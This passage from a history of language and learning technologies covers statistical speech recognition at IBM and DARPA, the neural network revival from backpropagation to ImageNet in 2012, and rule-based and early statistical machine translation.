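where each f is a fraction counted from the text and the weights λ are not negative and add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. "Camel" never follows "rode a", but it follows "a" once in 10,000 times and makes up one word in a million overall. The estimate is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.000001, or about 3 in 100,000. That is small, but clear speech can now outweigh it.

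The group again used perplexity to measure how much a language model helped. Perplexity is the number of equally likely choices for each word that would make the task as hard. If a model gives a test text of M words the probability P, its perplexity is P raised to the power −1/M. For example, if the model gives the four words of a test sentence probabilities of 1/10, 1/5, 1/2 and 1/100, their product is 1/10,000 and the perplexity is 10. According to Makhoul and Schwartz, the error rate rises roughly with the square root of perplexity, so a task with four times the perplexity produces about twice as many errors. Vocabulary size matters less than how freely speakers can combine the words.

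### Tangora

This work produced a system called Tangora, after Albert Tangora, who typed 147 words a minute for an hour in 1923. It had a vocabulary of 5,000 words and transcribed sentences that people read aloud from IBM's internal correspondence. By 1984 the system could keep up with the speaker, as Jelinek's group had promised its managers.

The group had made the task easier by requiring speakers to pause between words, keep a microphone close to the mouth, and first train the acoustic model on their own voices. So Tangora was far from Pierce's "phonetic typewriter". But the vocabulary kept growing. By 1989, according to Makhoul, Jelinek and colleagues, systems with similar restrictions got only 5 per cent of words wrong with a vocabulary of 20,000 words and a perplexity of 200. In 1969, Pierce had quoted that accuracy as the best anyone could do with small vocabularies.

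The IBM researchers did not think that trigrams described English well. Jelinek recalls that they were "sure" a model based on grammar would do better, and that they wanted a program to learn the grammar from examples. In 1987 they paid the University of Lancaster in England to mark the grammatical structure of a large number of sentences. They cared more about quantity than quality, and local housewives rather than linguists did the marking. After IBM had marked up 500,000 words of Canadian parliamentary debates, almost every additional sentence still required a new grammatical rule. Adding the parts of speech of the preceding words did not improve the language model either. Researchers kept using trigrams because nobody found anything that worked better in tests.

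### DARPA's common task

For years only a few organisations used hidden Markov models. In 1980 researchers from the Institute for Defense Analyses explained them at a workshop, which prompted BBN and AT&T, the owner of Bell Laboratories, to adopt them. Jelinek's group taught courses on its methods in Italy in 1980, at MIT in 1983 and in Austria in 1986.

Government funding returned in the mid-1980s. According to Makhoul and Schwartz, DARPA started a programme in continuous speech in 1984, along with several others. Liberman gives most of the credit to Charles Wayne, who he says began a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986. According to a biographical note in AI Magazine (2020), Wayne did not start managing programmes there until 1988, but Jelinek remembered him being at the agency in 1987.

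Wayne had to persuade officials who remembered Pierce's charge that speech researchers lived on "glamour" and "deceit". He required everyone he funded to work in a way that IBM's group already used internally. Every group received the same training recordings and was then tested on the same new recordings, and a program scored the output by a measure announced in advance. This became known as the common task method.

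A common task made it possible to judge small improvements. Suppose a group tried a new way of modelling the ends of words and its error rate fell from 6.0 to 5.4 per cent. In the 1970s programme, where each team had its own task, nobody could have told whether the gain came from the idea or from an easier test. With a common task, other groups could see the gain, copy the method and check whether their own error rates fell too. This answered Pierce's complaint that the typical speech project was "an experience, not an experiment".

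Automatic scoring also shifted researchers' aim from understanding speech towards transcribing it. ARPA's earlier programme had aimed at understanding and counted semantic errors, which people had to judge, whereas a computer could count wrong words. Makhoul, Jelinek and colleagues thought that speech recognition had advanced partly because its output was well defined, and that research on language understanding suffered because nobody could say exactly what a correct output was. Arthur Samuel had argued in 1973 that the field should aim for transcription first, and the new programme largely did.

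Many researchers disliked the method at first. Liberman reports that they complained the frequent tests made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten. They accepted it as its advantages became clear. Newcomers could start with a defined task and ready-made data. DARPA could show its critics a falling error rate each year, which protected the funding even though no product had yet made the technology indispensable.

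Statistical speech recognition required large collections of shared data. In 1987 Jelinek, who wanted to reduce IBM's spending on data, visited DARPA to explain why the country needed these collections. He thought a university should hold them because owners of text would charge a rich company like IBM too much for the rights. This led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which still distributes recordings and text to researchers.

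### How the errors fell

The programme's first large shared task was Resource Management, which consisted of sentences read aloud from a 1,000-word vocabulary about naval ships, such as "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" DARPA tested the groups on it every six to nine months. After each test they explained their methods to one another, and the successful ones spread quickly. Makhoul and Schwartz report that the programme's word error rate fell by a factor of five in five years, and give the size of several of the gains:

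| Change | Effect on word errors |
|---|---|
| Separate models for a sound in different contexts | Cut by about half |
| Measuring how the spectrum changes over time | Cut by about half |
| Better estimates for rarely observed sounds | Cut by about 20% |
| Allowing for the effect of one word on the next | Cut by about 20% |

If these gains had been independent, together they would have left about 16 per cent of the original errors, a sixfold reduction. That is close to the total that Makhoul and Schwartz report, though the gains probably overlapped. Liberman attributes the field's progress to a very large number of small improvements, which fits the decades as a whole, though two of the changes in the table were larger.

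More training data also helped on the naval task. Makhoul, Jelinek and colleagues report that, for a typical speaker, a system trained on 15 minutes of that person's speech got 8.9 per cent of words wrong, and one trained on 30 minutes got 5.5 per cent wrong. Makhoul and Schwartz warn that such large gains may have been peculiar to this task, because the test sentences followed the same patterns as the training sentences. On a later, more realistic task, doubling the data produced no significant improvement.

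Faster computers made much of this possible. Makhoul, Jelinek and colleagues estimated that recognising speech as fast as people spoke it took about a billion arithmetic operations a second. A machine of that speed could test an idea on ten hours of speech overnight, while one a tenth as fast needed four days. IBM's managers had correctly expected in 1971 that speech recognition would use a lot of computing power.

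Error rates from different years are hard to compare, because DARPA moved to a harder task whenever the groups had nearly mastered the current one. In 1989 systems for continuous speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a perplexity of 60 got 5 to 10 per cent of words wrong. In DARPA's test of February 1991 a system from SRI that did not need training for each speaker got 4.8 per cent wrong on the naval task. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues describe the tests of November 1992 to January 1993 in *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program*. By then the groups were transcribing sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, with vocabularies of 5,000 to more than 20,000 words, and questions that people had put to an air travel service in their own words. By 1996 the best laboratory systems got 5 to 10 per cent of words wrong on large vocabularies, for speakers they had never heard before,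 which matched the 1989 range even though the task was much harder.

The improvement was clearest in digit recognition, the simplest task. Bell's 1952 machine got 40 to 50 per cent of digits wrong with unfamiliar speakers, even when they spoke one digit at a time. By 1989, systems could recognise continuous strings of digits from unfamiliar speakers with a word error rate below 1 per cent.

These were still laboratory results. Makhoul and Schwartz note that error rates for individual speakers could be several times higher than the average, and that noise would raise them further. A chart in *Babel Overview* (2011), a presentation by IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research office, gives the error rate of human transcribers as 2 to 4 per cent. The chart's tasks run from read speech in the late 1980s to broadcasts and then to telephone conversations, which were much harder than anything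 in the early tests.

### How much of Pierce's case survived

Some leading researchers still thought the field lacked the necessary science. In 1989, Makhoul, Jelinek and colleagues listed "missing science" first among the barriers to progress and wrote that significant improvement would need much better models of speech. They hoped errors would fall by a factor of about five within ten years. According to Makhoul and Schwartz, a fall of that size took five years and came mainly from refining hidden Markov models. Victor Zue of MIT argued in *From Signals to Symbols to Meaning* (1991) that successful recognition would depend on understanding how people communicate by speech.

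At a National Academy of Sciences colloquium, Makhoul and Schwartz said that speech recognition had undergone a "paradigm shift", and most participants thought that the best systems made only about ten times as many errors as people. Stephen Levinson, who had helped to introduce hidden Markov models at AT&T, replied in *Speech Recognition Technology* (1994) that the field had made only technical progress. He compared it with ancient astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets by adding more and more circles to their orbits, without explaining the forces that moved them. He thought recognition needed a theory of meaning, from which the words would follow. He also borrowed the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's warning that climbing a tree is not the first step to the moon. He expected improvements to be "painfully slow" and machines to match people in 40 to 50 years.

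Levinson had a point about the tests, because the air travel task suited what machines could already do, and a low error rate on it was little evidence of how they would handle ordinary conversation. But his argument, like Pierce's, did not explain why progress should stop at any particular level, and the error rates were still falling when he wrote.

Pierce was right in his letter that speech research lacked proper experiments. Wayne's programme in effect adopted this criticism, and the field advanced quickly once everyone had to report the same measure on the same data. But Pierce was wrong, at least for dictation, that engineers had to wait for a scientific understanding of language. Tangora and its successors transcribed thousands of words with a model that represented only which words tend to follow which others. Liberman concludes that the order was the reverse of what Pierce expected,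 since the engineers' programs have become tools for the scientific study of speech.

That conclusion needs some qualification. The engineers did rely on science, but most of it was mathematics. Shannon's theory of communication and Baum's training procedure both existed before IBM's group began. The engineers also used a good deal of what phoneticians knew. The separate models for sounds in different contexts, which cut errors in half, applied the old observation that neighbouring sounds change each other. Also, nobody had yet built the general typewriter that Pierce called impossible.

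In 2009, Baker, Deng and colleagues reviewed the field in *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* and called speech recognition "far from being a solved problem". Hidden Markov models were still the dominant method after more than 30 years, and the simplest way to improve a system was still to train it on more speech from the task it had to do.

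## Neural networks revive, fall from favour and return, 1974–2012

### Those who kept working

In 1969 nobody knew how to train a network's hidden units. A method appeared within five years, but almost no one noticed it. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, described it in his 1974 thesis on forecasting, *Beyond Regression*, and applied it to a model of political nationalism. The method calculates, in one backward sweep through a model with many stages, how much each parameter contributed to the final error. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, had described much the same calculation in 1970 as a way of tracking rounding errors. *Backprop*, a page on Papernotes, a web guide to well-known papers, describes the result as buried until 1986.

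Shun-ichi Amari at the University of Tokyo developed mathematical theories of how networks could form associations and concepts. Kunihiko Fukushima studied vision at the laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. In 1980 he described a network whose units each examined a small patch of the picture. The same detector was repeated across the whole picture, so the network could still recognise a shape that had moved. Stephen Grossberg, at MIT and then at Boston University, wrote equations for networks that could learn new categories without losing old ones.

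None of these people needed much money. Amari and Grossberg had university posts, Fukushima's employer wanted to understand sight for its own reasons, and Werbos went on to work for the US Department of Energy. Paper, pencil and small simulations were cheap, which may be why this work lasted when projects that had to pay engineers to build machines did not. The work also had a journal, *Biological Cybernetics*. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, cited five papers the journal had published between 1976 and 1980, two of them by Amari.

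### Hopfield's network

John Hopfield, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology and Bell Laboratories, wanted a memory that could recover a whole item from part of it, such as a full journal reference from one author's name and the year. In his network every unit can connect to every other, and each is either on or off. To store a pattern, the designer adds 1 to the weight between any two units in the same state and subtracts 1 if their states differ. To recall it, the user sets the units to an incomplete or damaged version. At random moments each unit adds up its weighted inputs, then switches on if the sum is above zero and off if it is below. Hopfield defined an "energy", −½ΣTᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ, where Tᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and Vᵢ is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. He showed that no switch can raise this energy if the weight between two units is the same in both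 directions. The network therefore settles like a ball rolling into a valley, usually at the stored pattern nearest to where it started. With 100 units it recalled 5 patterns almost perfectly. With 15 patterns, about half came back with fewer than five errors and the rest were lost, so the capacity is about 0.15 patterns per unit.

This gave physicists a reason to care about neural networks, since the same equations describe certain magnets. It did not solve the problem of 1969, because a formula sets the weights and there are no hidden units to train.

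### Back-propagation

David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams of the University of California, San Diego, and Geoffrey Hinton of Carnegie Mellon published a training method for hidden units in 1986. They credited David Parker and Yann LeCun with finding variants independently. Their method, back-propagation, starts with a change to the unit. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect at all and gives the learning procedure nothing to go on. They replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve. If x is the weighted sum of a unit's inputs, its output is

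y = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and the slope of this curve is y(1 − y). Each unit also has a bias, an adjustable number added to its sum, which does the job of a threshold.

Training then repeats four steps.

1. **Forward pass.** The program sets the inputs and calculates the output of each layer in turn, from the bottom to the top.
2. **Error.** It compares the final output y with the desired output d. The error is E = ½(y − d)², added up over the output units if there are several.
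3. **Chain rule.** It works out how fast E changes as each unit's sum changes, a quantity called δ. For an output unit, δ = (y − d) × y(1 − y). A hidden unit affects the error only through the units it feeds, so the program multiplies each of their δs by the connecting weight, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the hidden unit's own slope.
4. **Weight update.** The error changes with a weight at the rate of δ, for the unit the weight leads to, times the output of the unit it comes from. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces E.

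The third step gives the method its name, because the δs of one layer are calculated from those of the layer above. This lets a single backward pass find the effect of every weight, with about as much computation as the forward pass. Changing each weight slightly and running the network again would also find these effects, but a network with 18,000 weights would need 18,000 runs for every correction.

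In this example, a small network with two inputs, two hidden units (A and B) and one output unit learns exclusive-or. Its starting weights are invented but lie between −0.3 and 0.3, the range Rumelhart and his co-workers used. The first input is on and the second is off, so the right answer is 1.

In the forward pass, A's sum is 0.2 and its output is 0.550. B's sum is −0.2 and its output is 0.450. The output unit's sum is 0.3 × 0.550 − 0.1 × 0.450, or 0.120, which gives an answer of 0.530. The error is ½(0.530 − 1)², or 0.110.

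In the backward pass, the output unit's δ is (0.530 − 1) × 0.530 × 0.470, or −0.117. A's δ is −0.117 × 0.3 × 0.550 × 0.450, or −0.0087. B's connection to the output is negative, so its δ is positive: −0.117 × (−0.1) × 0.450 × 0.550, or 0.0029. With steps of half the calculated rate, the weights change as follows.

| Weight | Before | Rate of change of error | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to A | 0.2 | −0.0087 | 0.2043 |
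| Second input to A | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Bias of A | 0 | −0.0087 | 0.0043 |
| First input to B | −0.2 | 0.0029 | −0.2014 |
| Second input to B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Bias of B | 0 | 0.0029 | −0.0014 |
| A to output | 0.3 | −0.0644 | 0.3322 |
| B to output | −0.1 | −0.0527 | −0.0736 |
| Bias of output | 0 | −0.1171 | 0.0585 |

The weights from the second input stay the same because that input was off and did not contribute to the error. Running the network again gives 0.552 instead of 0.530, and the error falls to 0.100. The same update also raises the answer for "both off" from 0.525 to 0.547, although the correct answer is 0. The next examples have to bring it back down, which is why a task with only four cases takes hundreds of rounds.

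### What the 1986 papers showed

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams report in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that one exclusive-or network needed 558 sweeps through the four inputs. They trained networks on this task hundreds of times and failed twice. Both failures ended in the same local minimum, a state in which every small change makes the error worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. In that state, the network answered 0.5 to two of the four inputs. The figure of 2,232 that Papert wondered at counts each input in the 558 sweeps separately.

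Rumelhart and colleagues also trained networks on parity, with up to eight inputs. With four inputs, the hidden units learned to count how many inputs were off. The researchers wrote that they had not thought of this solution before the network produced it.

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a four-page letter in *Nature*, reached far more readers. One of its networks learned to tell whether a row of six points was symmetrical, using two hidden units and 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows. Another learned the relationships in two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it had to name the relative. The trees contained 104 such facts, and after 1,500 sweeps through 100 of them, the network also got the other four right.

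Four test cases are very few, and the hidden units were the more interesting result. The inputs had only one unit for each person and contained nothing about families, yet one hidden unit learned to separate the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Perceptrons had always depended on tests that somebody had chosen or wired up beforehand, whereas this network learned its own.

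In the letter, Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof that training would find the best weights, only long experience that it rarely got badly stuck. They also said that the procedure was not a plausible model of learning in brains. They were bolder in the longer chapter, where they claimed to have shown that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer machines was "misplaced". One of their two sponsors was the Office of Naval Research, which had paid for Rosenblatt's perceptron. The other, the System Development Foundation, got its money from the sale of the company that had come last in ARPA's speech trials.

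### NETtalk and the digit reader

After toy problems such as exclusive-or and family trees, researchers demonstrated neural networks on more realistic tasks. NETtalk turned English spelling into speech sounds, which commercial machines did with rules and a long list of exceptions. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) gave NETtalk a window of seven letters, from which it had to produce the sound of the middle one. The network had 80 hidden units and 18,629 weights.

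They trained it on 1,024 words of a first-grade child's conversation. At first it made the same sound for every vowel and another for every consonant, so it seemed to babble. After ten passes a listener could understand it, and after fifty it got 95 per cent of the sounds right. On 439 further words from the same child it got 78 per cent of the sounds right. At that rate, if mistakes fell at random, it would get every sound right in a five-sound word less than a third of the time. Many of the mistakes were close to the right sound, however, such as the "th" of "these" for the "th" of "thesis".

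A second experiment measured what the hidden units contributed. On the 1,000 most common English words, a network without hidden units levelled off at 82 per cent, while one with 120 reached 98 per cent. Tested on a dictionary of 20,012 words, the larger network started at 77 per cent and rose to 90 after five passes through the dictionary. A one-layer network could therefore learn most of English pronunciation, and the hidden units helped with the rest. The long list of sponsors that Sejnowski and Rosenberg thanked, including the National Science Foundation, the Air Force, DARPA and IBM, shows how far neural networks had recovered.

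LeCun joined Bell Laboratories in 1988. A group there had already built a reader for handwritten postcodes that combined neural networks with older techniques, as Denker, Gardner and colleagues (1988) explain in *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*. LeCun's version relied on back-propagation for nearly everything but restricted the connections, using small repeated detectors like Fukushima's. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) report an error rate of 1 per cent on digits from real American mail when the machine could reject about 9 per cent of them. Guinness World Records, in *First neural network to identify handwritten characters*, gives a success rate of 95 per cent and reports that organisations widely adopted the system in the early 1990s.

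The training set had 7,291 handwritten and 2,549 printed digits, and the handwritten test set had 2,007. Contractors to the Postal Service had already found the postcode on each envelope and cut it into separate digits, and LeCun and colleagues acknowledged that some of these steps were very hard. The task was still harder than telling X from E, which was a good result for a perceptron in the 1950s, because the digits were in strangers' handwriting and some were unreadable or wrongly labelled.

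### Minsky and Papert's reply

Minsky and Papert answered in 1988 by reissuing *Perceptrons* with a new prologue and epilogue. They left the original text unchanged because they thought little of significance had changed since 1969. They argued that back-propagation was a kind of hill-climbing, which can get stuck. They also argued that the successes came from very small problems, and that nobody had examined how the training time and the size of the weights would grow on larger ones. They expected intelligence to need many specialised networks working together, rather than one large uniform network.

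The 1986 results support this argument more than its targets admitted. The exclusive-or network needed 2,232 presentations. Four-input parity, the same problem with twice as many inputs, needed 2,825 sweeps through 16 patterns, or 45,200 presentations, about twenty times as many. The comparison is rough because the two networks had different layouts, but Minsky and Papert had this sort of growth in mind.

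The symmetry network has the other defect. The three weights on each side of the centre have sizes in the ratio 1:2:4, though not in that order, so the two halves cancel only when they mirror each other. If a network for a row of 400 points used the same scheme, its largest weight would be 2¹⁹⁹ times its smallest, a number with 60 digits. The elegant solution that so pleased its discoverers would therefore not have scaled up, although a network with 400 hidden units could use small weights by comparing the 200 mirror pairs one by one.

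Parity itself has remained hard to learn. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah explained why in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). If the answer depends on the parity of an unknown set of inputs, the slope of the error is almost the same whichever set it is, so it gives the training procedure almost no information about which way to adjust the weights.

Minsky and Papert wrongly supposed that such problems were typical. Flipping any one point reverses the answer to a parity question, but a picture of a seven is still a seven after one point changes. On tasks like recognising a seven, larger networks turned out to be easier to train. NETtalk learned faster and reached higher accuracy as Sejnowski and Rosenberg added hidden units. Rumelhart and colleagues had seen the same effect with exclusive-or, where going from 2 hidden units to 32 halved the number of presentations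 needed for training. They suggested in *Nature* that extra connections create paths around the places where a small network gets stuck. Nobody had proved this, and as of 1988 nobody had tried it on a very large network.

### The second dismissal

Olazaran describes the late 1980s as reopening a controversy that had been settled against neural networks twenty years earlier. In his 2017 foreword to the reissue of the 1988 expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, Léon Bottou, a colleague of LeCun's, recalls first reading the book in "the second age of neural networks". The research then "died again", he writes, and came back two decades later under the name of deep learning. In a 2015 talk, *Perceptrons Revisited*, he referred to the field's "extinction cycles".

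Neural networks fell from favour partly because of a rival method from the same laboratory. In 1992 Bernhard Boser and Isabelle Guyon, who had both worked on Bell's digit readers, and the statistician Vladimir Vapnik published what became known as the support vector machine. It separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap on either side. Instead of learning features, it uses a mathematical shortcut called the kernel to take account of a huge number of fixed ones.

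One common kernel covers every product of up to k inputs. When inputs are 0 or 1, such a product is 1 only if all its inputs are 1, so these products are the same tests that Minsky and Papert had used to define order. For a picture of 400 points and k = 4 there are more than a billion tests, too many for Rosenblatt to have wired up, but the kernel makes it unnecessary to list them. The support vector machine was in effect a perceptron, with one layer of adjustable weights and a much better way of choosing them.

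The training problem for a support vector machine has a single best solution, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum and the result doesn't depend on the starting weights. Vapnik also had a theory of how well the method should do on new examples. Support vector machines were also about as accurate as neural networks. In 1998 LeCun, Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner compared many methods on 10,000 handwritten digits. Their best-known network got 0.95 per cent wrong, and one support vector machine got 1.1 per cent wrong. When they added distorted copies of the training digits, both kinds of system reached 0.8 per cent. Given those figures, it was reasonable for a researcher to choose the method that was easier to understand.

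Networks with more layers might have performed better, but they were very hard to train. Sepp Hochreiter analysed the reason in a Munich diploma thesis in 1991, and Bengio and others published a similar analysis in 1994. The error signal shrinks as it passes down through the layers. In the worked example, the output unit's δ was −0.117, and one layer down, A's was 13 times smaller and B's 40 times smaller. The slope y(1 − y) is never more than 0.25, so with weights of 1 or less along a single chain of units, ten layers shrink the signal to a millionth of its size or less, and the bottom layers hardly learn.

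By about 2000 the name "neural networks" had become a handicap. Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt of Microsoft recorded in 2003 that the organisers of the field's main conference, Neural Information Processing Systems, had found that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" were more likely to be. This is a correlation, and the weaker papers may have used the older term. Neural networks also met resistance in computer vision. As late as 2012 LeCun withdrew a paper from a leading vision conference in protest at its reviews. The paper, on labelling the parts of a scene, reported better results than earlier methods on standard tests, and a machine learning conference accepted it the same year.

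Neural networks never went out of use, however. The cheque-reading system in the 1998 paper was handling several million cheques a day, but LeCun spent much of the following years on a format for scanned documents. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which pays scientists in different places to work together, funded a small programme on neural computation. Hinton directed it, and LeCun and Bengio were among its members. The funding was modest but steady, and the institute did not ask for a product.

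In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh found a way round the shrinking signal. They trained a deep network one layer at a time, each layer learning to model the output of the one below without any labels, and used the correct answers only at the end. The network got 1.25 per cent of the 10,000 digits wrong, against 1.4 per cent for a support vector machine that had no more information about the layout of the picture, a difference of 15 digits. The result persuaded some people to try deep networks again, though layer-by-layer training proved unnecessary. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and others in Switzerland trained large networks with plain back-propagation on a graphics processor, a chip designed for video games, and cut the error to 0.35 per cent.

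### ImageNet, 2012

By then, recognising handwritten digits was too easy a test to show much about which methods were better. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had collected ImageNet, millions of photographs from the internet that paid workers on a crowdsourcing site had sorted into categories. An annual contest began in 2010. Competitors trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, many of them hard to tell apart, such as breeds of dog. A program could make five guesses for each new picture, and was counted wrong only if none was right.

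In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered the ImageNet contest with a network that had eight layers of adjustable weights and 60 million parameters. They got 15.3 per cent wrong, against 26.2 per cent for the next best team, which did not use a neural network. Their result came from averaging seven networks, two of which had trained on additional ImageNet pictures, but five networks without that help still got only 16.4 per cent wrong. That was about ten points better than the next team, whereas rival methods in the digit contests had been a few tenths of a point apart. Others had set the test, and the data was available to everyone. Within two years nearly all the leading entries were neural networks.

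*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes a network that took five to six days to train on two consumer graphics cards. Much of its design was old.

| Ingredient | Origin |
|---|---|
| Back-propagation | Derived in the 1970s, demonstrated in 1986 |
| Momentum (each step keeps part of the last one) | In the 1986 *Nature* letter, with the same setting of 0.9 |
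| Weight decay (all weights shrink slightly at each step) | In the same letter |
| Small detectors repeated across the picture | Fukushima in 1980, trained by back-propagation in 1989 |
| Units that output their sum if positive and 0 if not | Fukushima in the late 1960s, revived around 2010 |
| Dropout (switching off half the units at random in training) | Hinton's group, 2012 |
| Graphics processors | General use from the mid-2000s |
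| 1.2 million labelled photographs | 2009–2010 |

Rectified linear units dealt with the shrinking error signal. Such a unit has a slope of exactly 1 whenever it is on, so the signal passes back through it at full strength, and researchers no longer had to train the layers one by one. People could have made this simple change in 1986. Dropout, the only ingredient that was new in 2012, kept the network from memorising its training pictures.

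Papert was surely right that researchers could have trained an exclusive-or network in 1970, but nobody then or in 1986 had the data and computing power to run the 2012 experiment. The Toronto network had about 3,200 times as many weights as NETtalk and learned from about 120 times as many pictures as LeCun's digit reader. In 1987 a VAX, a good laboratory computer, could train a network of 10,000 weights on about two letters a second. At that rate, training 60 million weights with 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs would have taken about 10,000 years. Even this estimate is too low, because the repeated detectors use each of their weights many times in every picture.

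## Machine translation returns with rules and then statistics, 1968–2006

Machine translation survived the 1970s because a few organisations had more text than their translators could handle and were willing to read imperfect output, rather than because it was cheap, as neural network research was. Most American research funding had ended by 1968, and the systems that spread over the next twenty years relied on hand-written rules and very large dictionaries.

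### Systran at the Air Force

Peter Toma, a Hungarian emigrant, developed Systran, the most widely used of these systems. *Systran Development at the EC Commission 1976 to 1992* (Pigott, 1993) gives an insider's history. Toma moved to California in 1956 and wrote his first translation programs while operating computers at the California Institute of Technology. He distrusted linguistic theory and wanted to fit translation to what a computer could do.

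After the ALPAC report, Toma got money from the German research foundation in Bonn. He had a working prototype in 1967 and finished debugging it at the University of Bonn late in 1968. The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division installed a version in 1969 to translate Russian scientific and technical texts. Bostad's *Quality Control Procedures in Modification of the Air Force Russian-English MT System* (1981) dates the start of its regular operation to July 1970. *Optimization of Systran System*, by Toma, Kozilik and Perwin, describes work that the Air Force paid for from October 1970.

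By the mid-1970s the division was passing on nearly half of its machine-translated text without post-editing. Ten years later it was translating 50,000 to 60,000 Russian pages a year for several hundred engineers and scientists. These readers knew their subjects well and used the translations alongside many other sources, including abstracts and published translations of journals. ALPAC had counted the extra time such readers would need to read raw output instead of a human translation of the same text, but many of them might otherwise have had no translation at all.

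A CIA paper written more than 20 years after the first experiments also differed from ALPAC on the need for machine translation. It required a translation system to provide faster translations and make up for a shortage of human translators, whereas ALPAC had found a surplus. The Air Force's heavy use of machine translation is weak evidence of quality, since it shows only that readers thought the output worth having.

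### Systran at the European Commission

The European Commission worked in several languages, and its officials often wanted to know quickly what a document contained. ALPAC had never examined this need. Toma approached the Commission in 1975, and work started in February 1976 on translating abstracts about food science from English into French. Pigott was one of six translators assigned to it. After two months the other five went back to ordinary translation because they saw little future in the system.

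One early translation began *sur l'autre main*, a word-for-word rendering of "on the other hand", where a French writer would put *d'autre part*. Pigott added a dictionary of idioms to prevent such errors, and the system improved mostly through individual corrections like this. The developers found that a colon in real documents usually marks the end of a sentence, and translations improved considerably once the program treated it that way. Words that can be more than one part of speech were a harder problem. They make up over 40 per cent of a typical English sentence, and "light", for example, can be a noun, a verb or an adjective. Some of these choices took several thousand lines of code to program.

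Quality varied between languages. For some subjects, Pigott judged translations from French into Italian almost comparable to a person's. He found translations into German still "generally far from satisfactory" after ten years, mainly because of German word order. He gives no measurements and had spent 17 years on the project, but his frankness about German makes the rest of his account easier to believe.

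The Commission's translators resisted the system for more than ten years, but by 1993 it was translating almost 1,500 texts a month, averaging six pages each. Pigott attributed this to better dictionaries and computer networks, and to a much greater need for "rapid, medium-quality translation".

### Météo and the large programmes

Canada had a different need, because its government publishes in both English and French. Hutchins dates the Météo system, which a group at the University of Montreal developed to translate weather reports, to 1976. Forecasts are repetitive, urgent and tedious to translate, and they use a small vocabulary in a clipped style with almost no tensed verbs. Météo worked because its designers had chosen a kind of text that avoids most of the ambiguity that had troubled Bar-Hillel. A "front" in a forecast, for example, is always a boundary between air masses. At first,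 Météo translated about four-fifths of the sentences unaided and passed the rest to human translators.

Government programmes of the 1980s were more ambitious. Most used indirect translation, in which a program converts a sentence into an abstract representation of its structure or meaning and then generates the translation from that. The European Communities funded Eurotra, which aimed to translate between all their official languages. The Commission's advisers were so confident in Eurotra that they recommended against adding German to Systran, and the Commission did not accept until 1982 that Eurotra would not be ready in the foreseeable future. Hutchins, in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*, credits Eurotra with stimulating research but notes that it never produced a large-scale working system.

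In Japan, the government-funded Mu project at Kyoto University translated abstracts of scientific papers between Japanese and English. A later project, CICC, brought in partners from China, Indonesia and Thailand. Japanese computer companies also sold systems, mainly for commercial and technical documents. Japanese and English differ far more than French and English do, and the results were poor. In *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994) report a January 1994 test in which readers judged how much of the meaning of Japanese news stories the translations kept. NEC's system scored 0.223 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no other system in the Japanese test scored higher. The best French system scored 0.786.

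Hutchins argues that before 1966 researchers had hardly considered how "less than perfect" translation might be useful, so ALPAC found that the field had failed by its own standard. Systran and Météo succeeded by meeting a lower or narrower standard.

### IBM turns to translation

In the mid-1980s Jelinek and his colleague Robert Mercer spent their after-lunch walks looking for other uses for IBM's speech recognition methods. They came up with translation and the stock market, and started on translation in 1987. They chose to translate into English so that they could judge the results themselves, and from French because it is fairly close to English and the Canadian parliament publishes its proceedings, called Hansards, in both languages. None of the group spoke French, so four of them took a two-week course.

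They reused the noisy-channel model from speech recognition. The program treats a French sentence f as an English sentence e that came out of the channel in French, and looks for the e that makes

P(f|e) × P(e)

largest. The first factor is the translation model, which scores how well the French words match the English ones. The second is an English language model of the kind the speech group already used. It may seem odd to translate French by modelling how English turns into French, but this arrangement means that the translation model need not know English grammar. In one experiment the group cut up English sentences of ten words or fewer and used a trigram model to put the words back in order. It recovered 24 of 38 sentences exactly and the meaning of another eight. One of the failures was "In our missions research organization has two."

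The group submitted its first results to the 1988 Coling computational linguistics conference, and an anonymous referee recommended rejection. In the report, dated 1 March 1988 and quoted by Jelinek, the referee agreed that Weaver had recognised the validity of a statistical approach in 1949, but wrote that the approach had been "universally recognized as mistaken by 1950" and added, "The crude force of computers is not science."

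The conference must have accepted some version of the work, because *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988) appears in its proceedings. The referee was also wrong about the history. According to Hutchins, the first researchers took up statistical methods in the early 1950s, and the approach disappeared only in the early 1960s.

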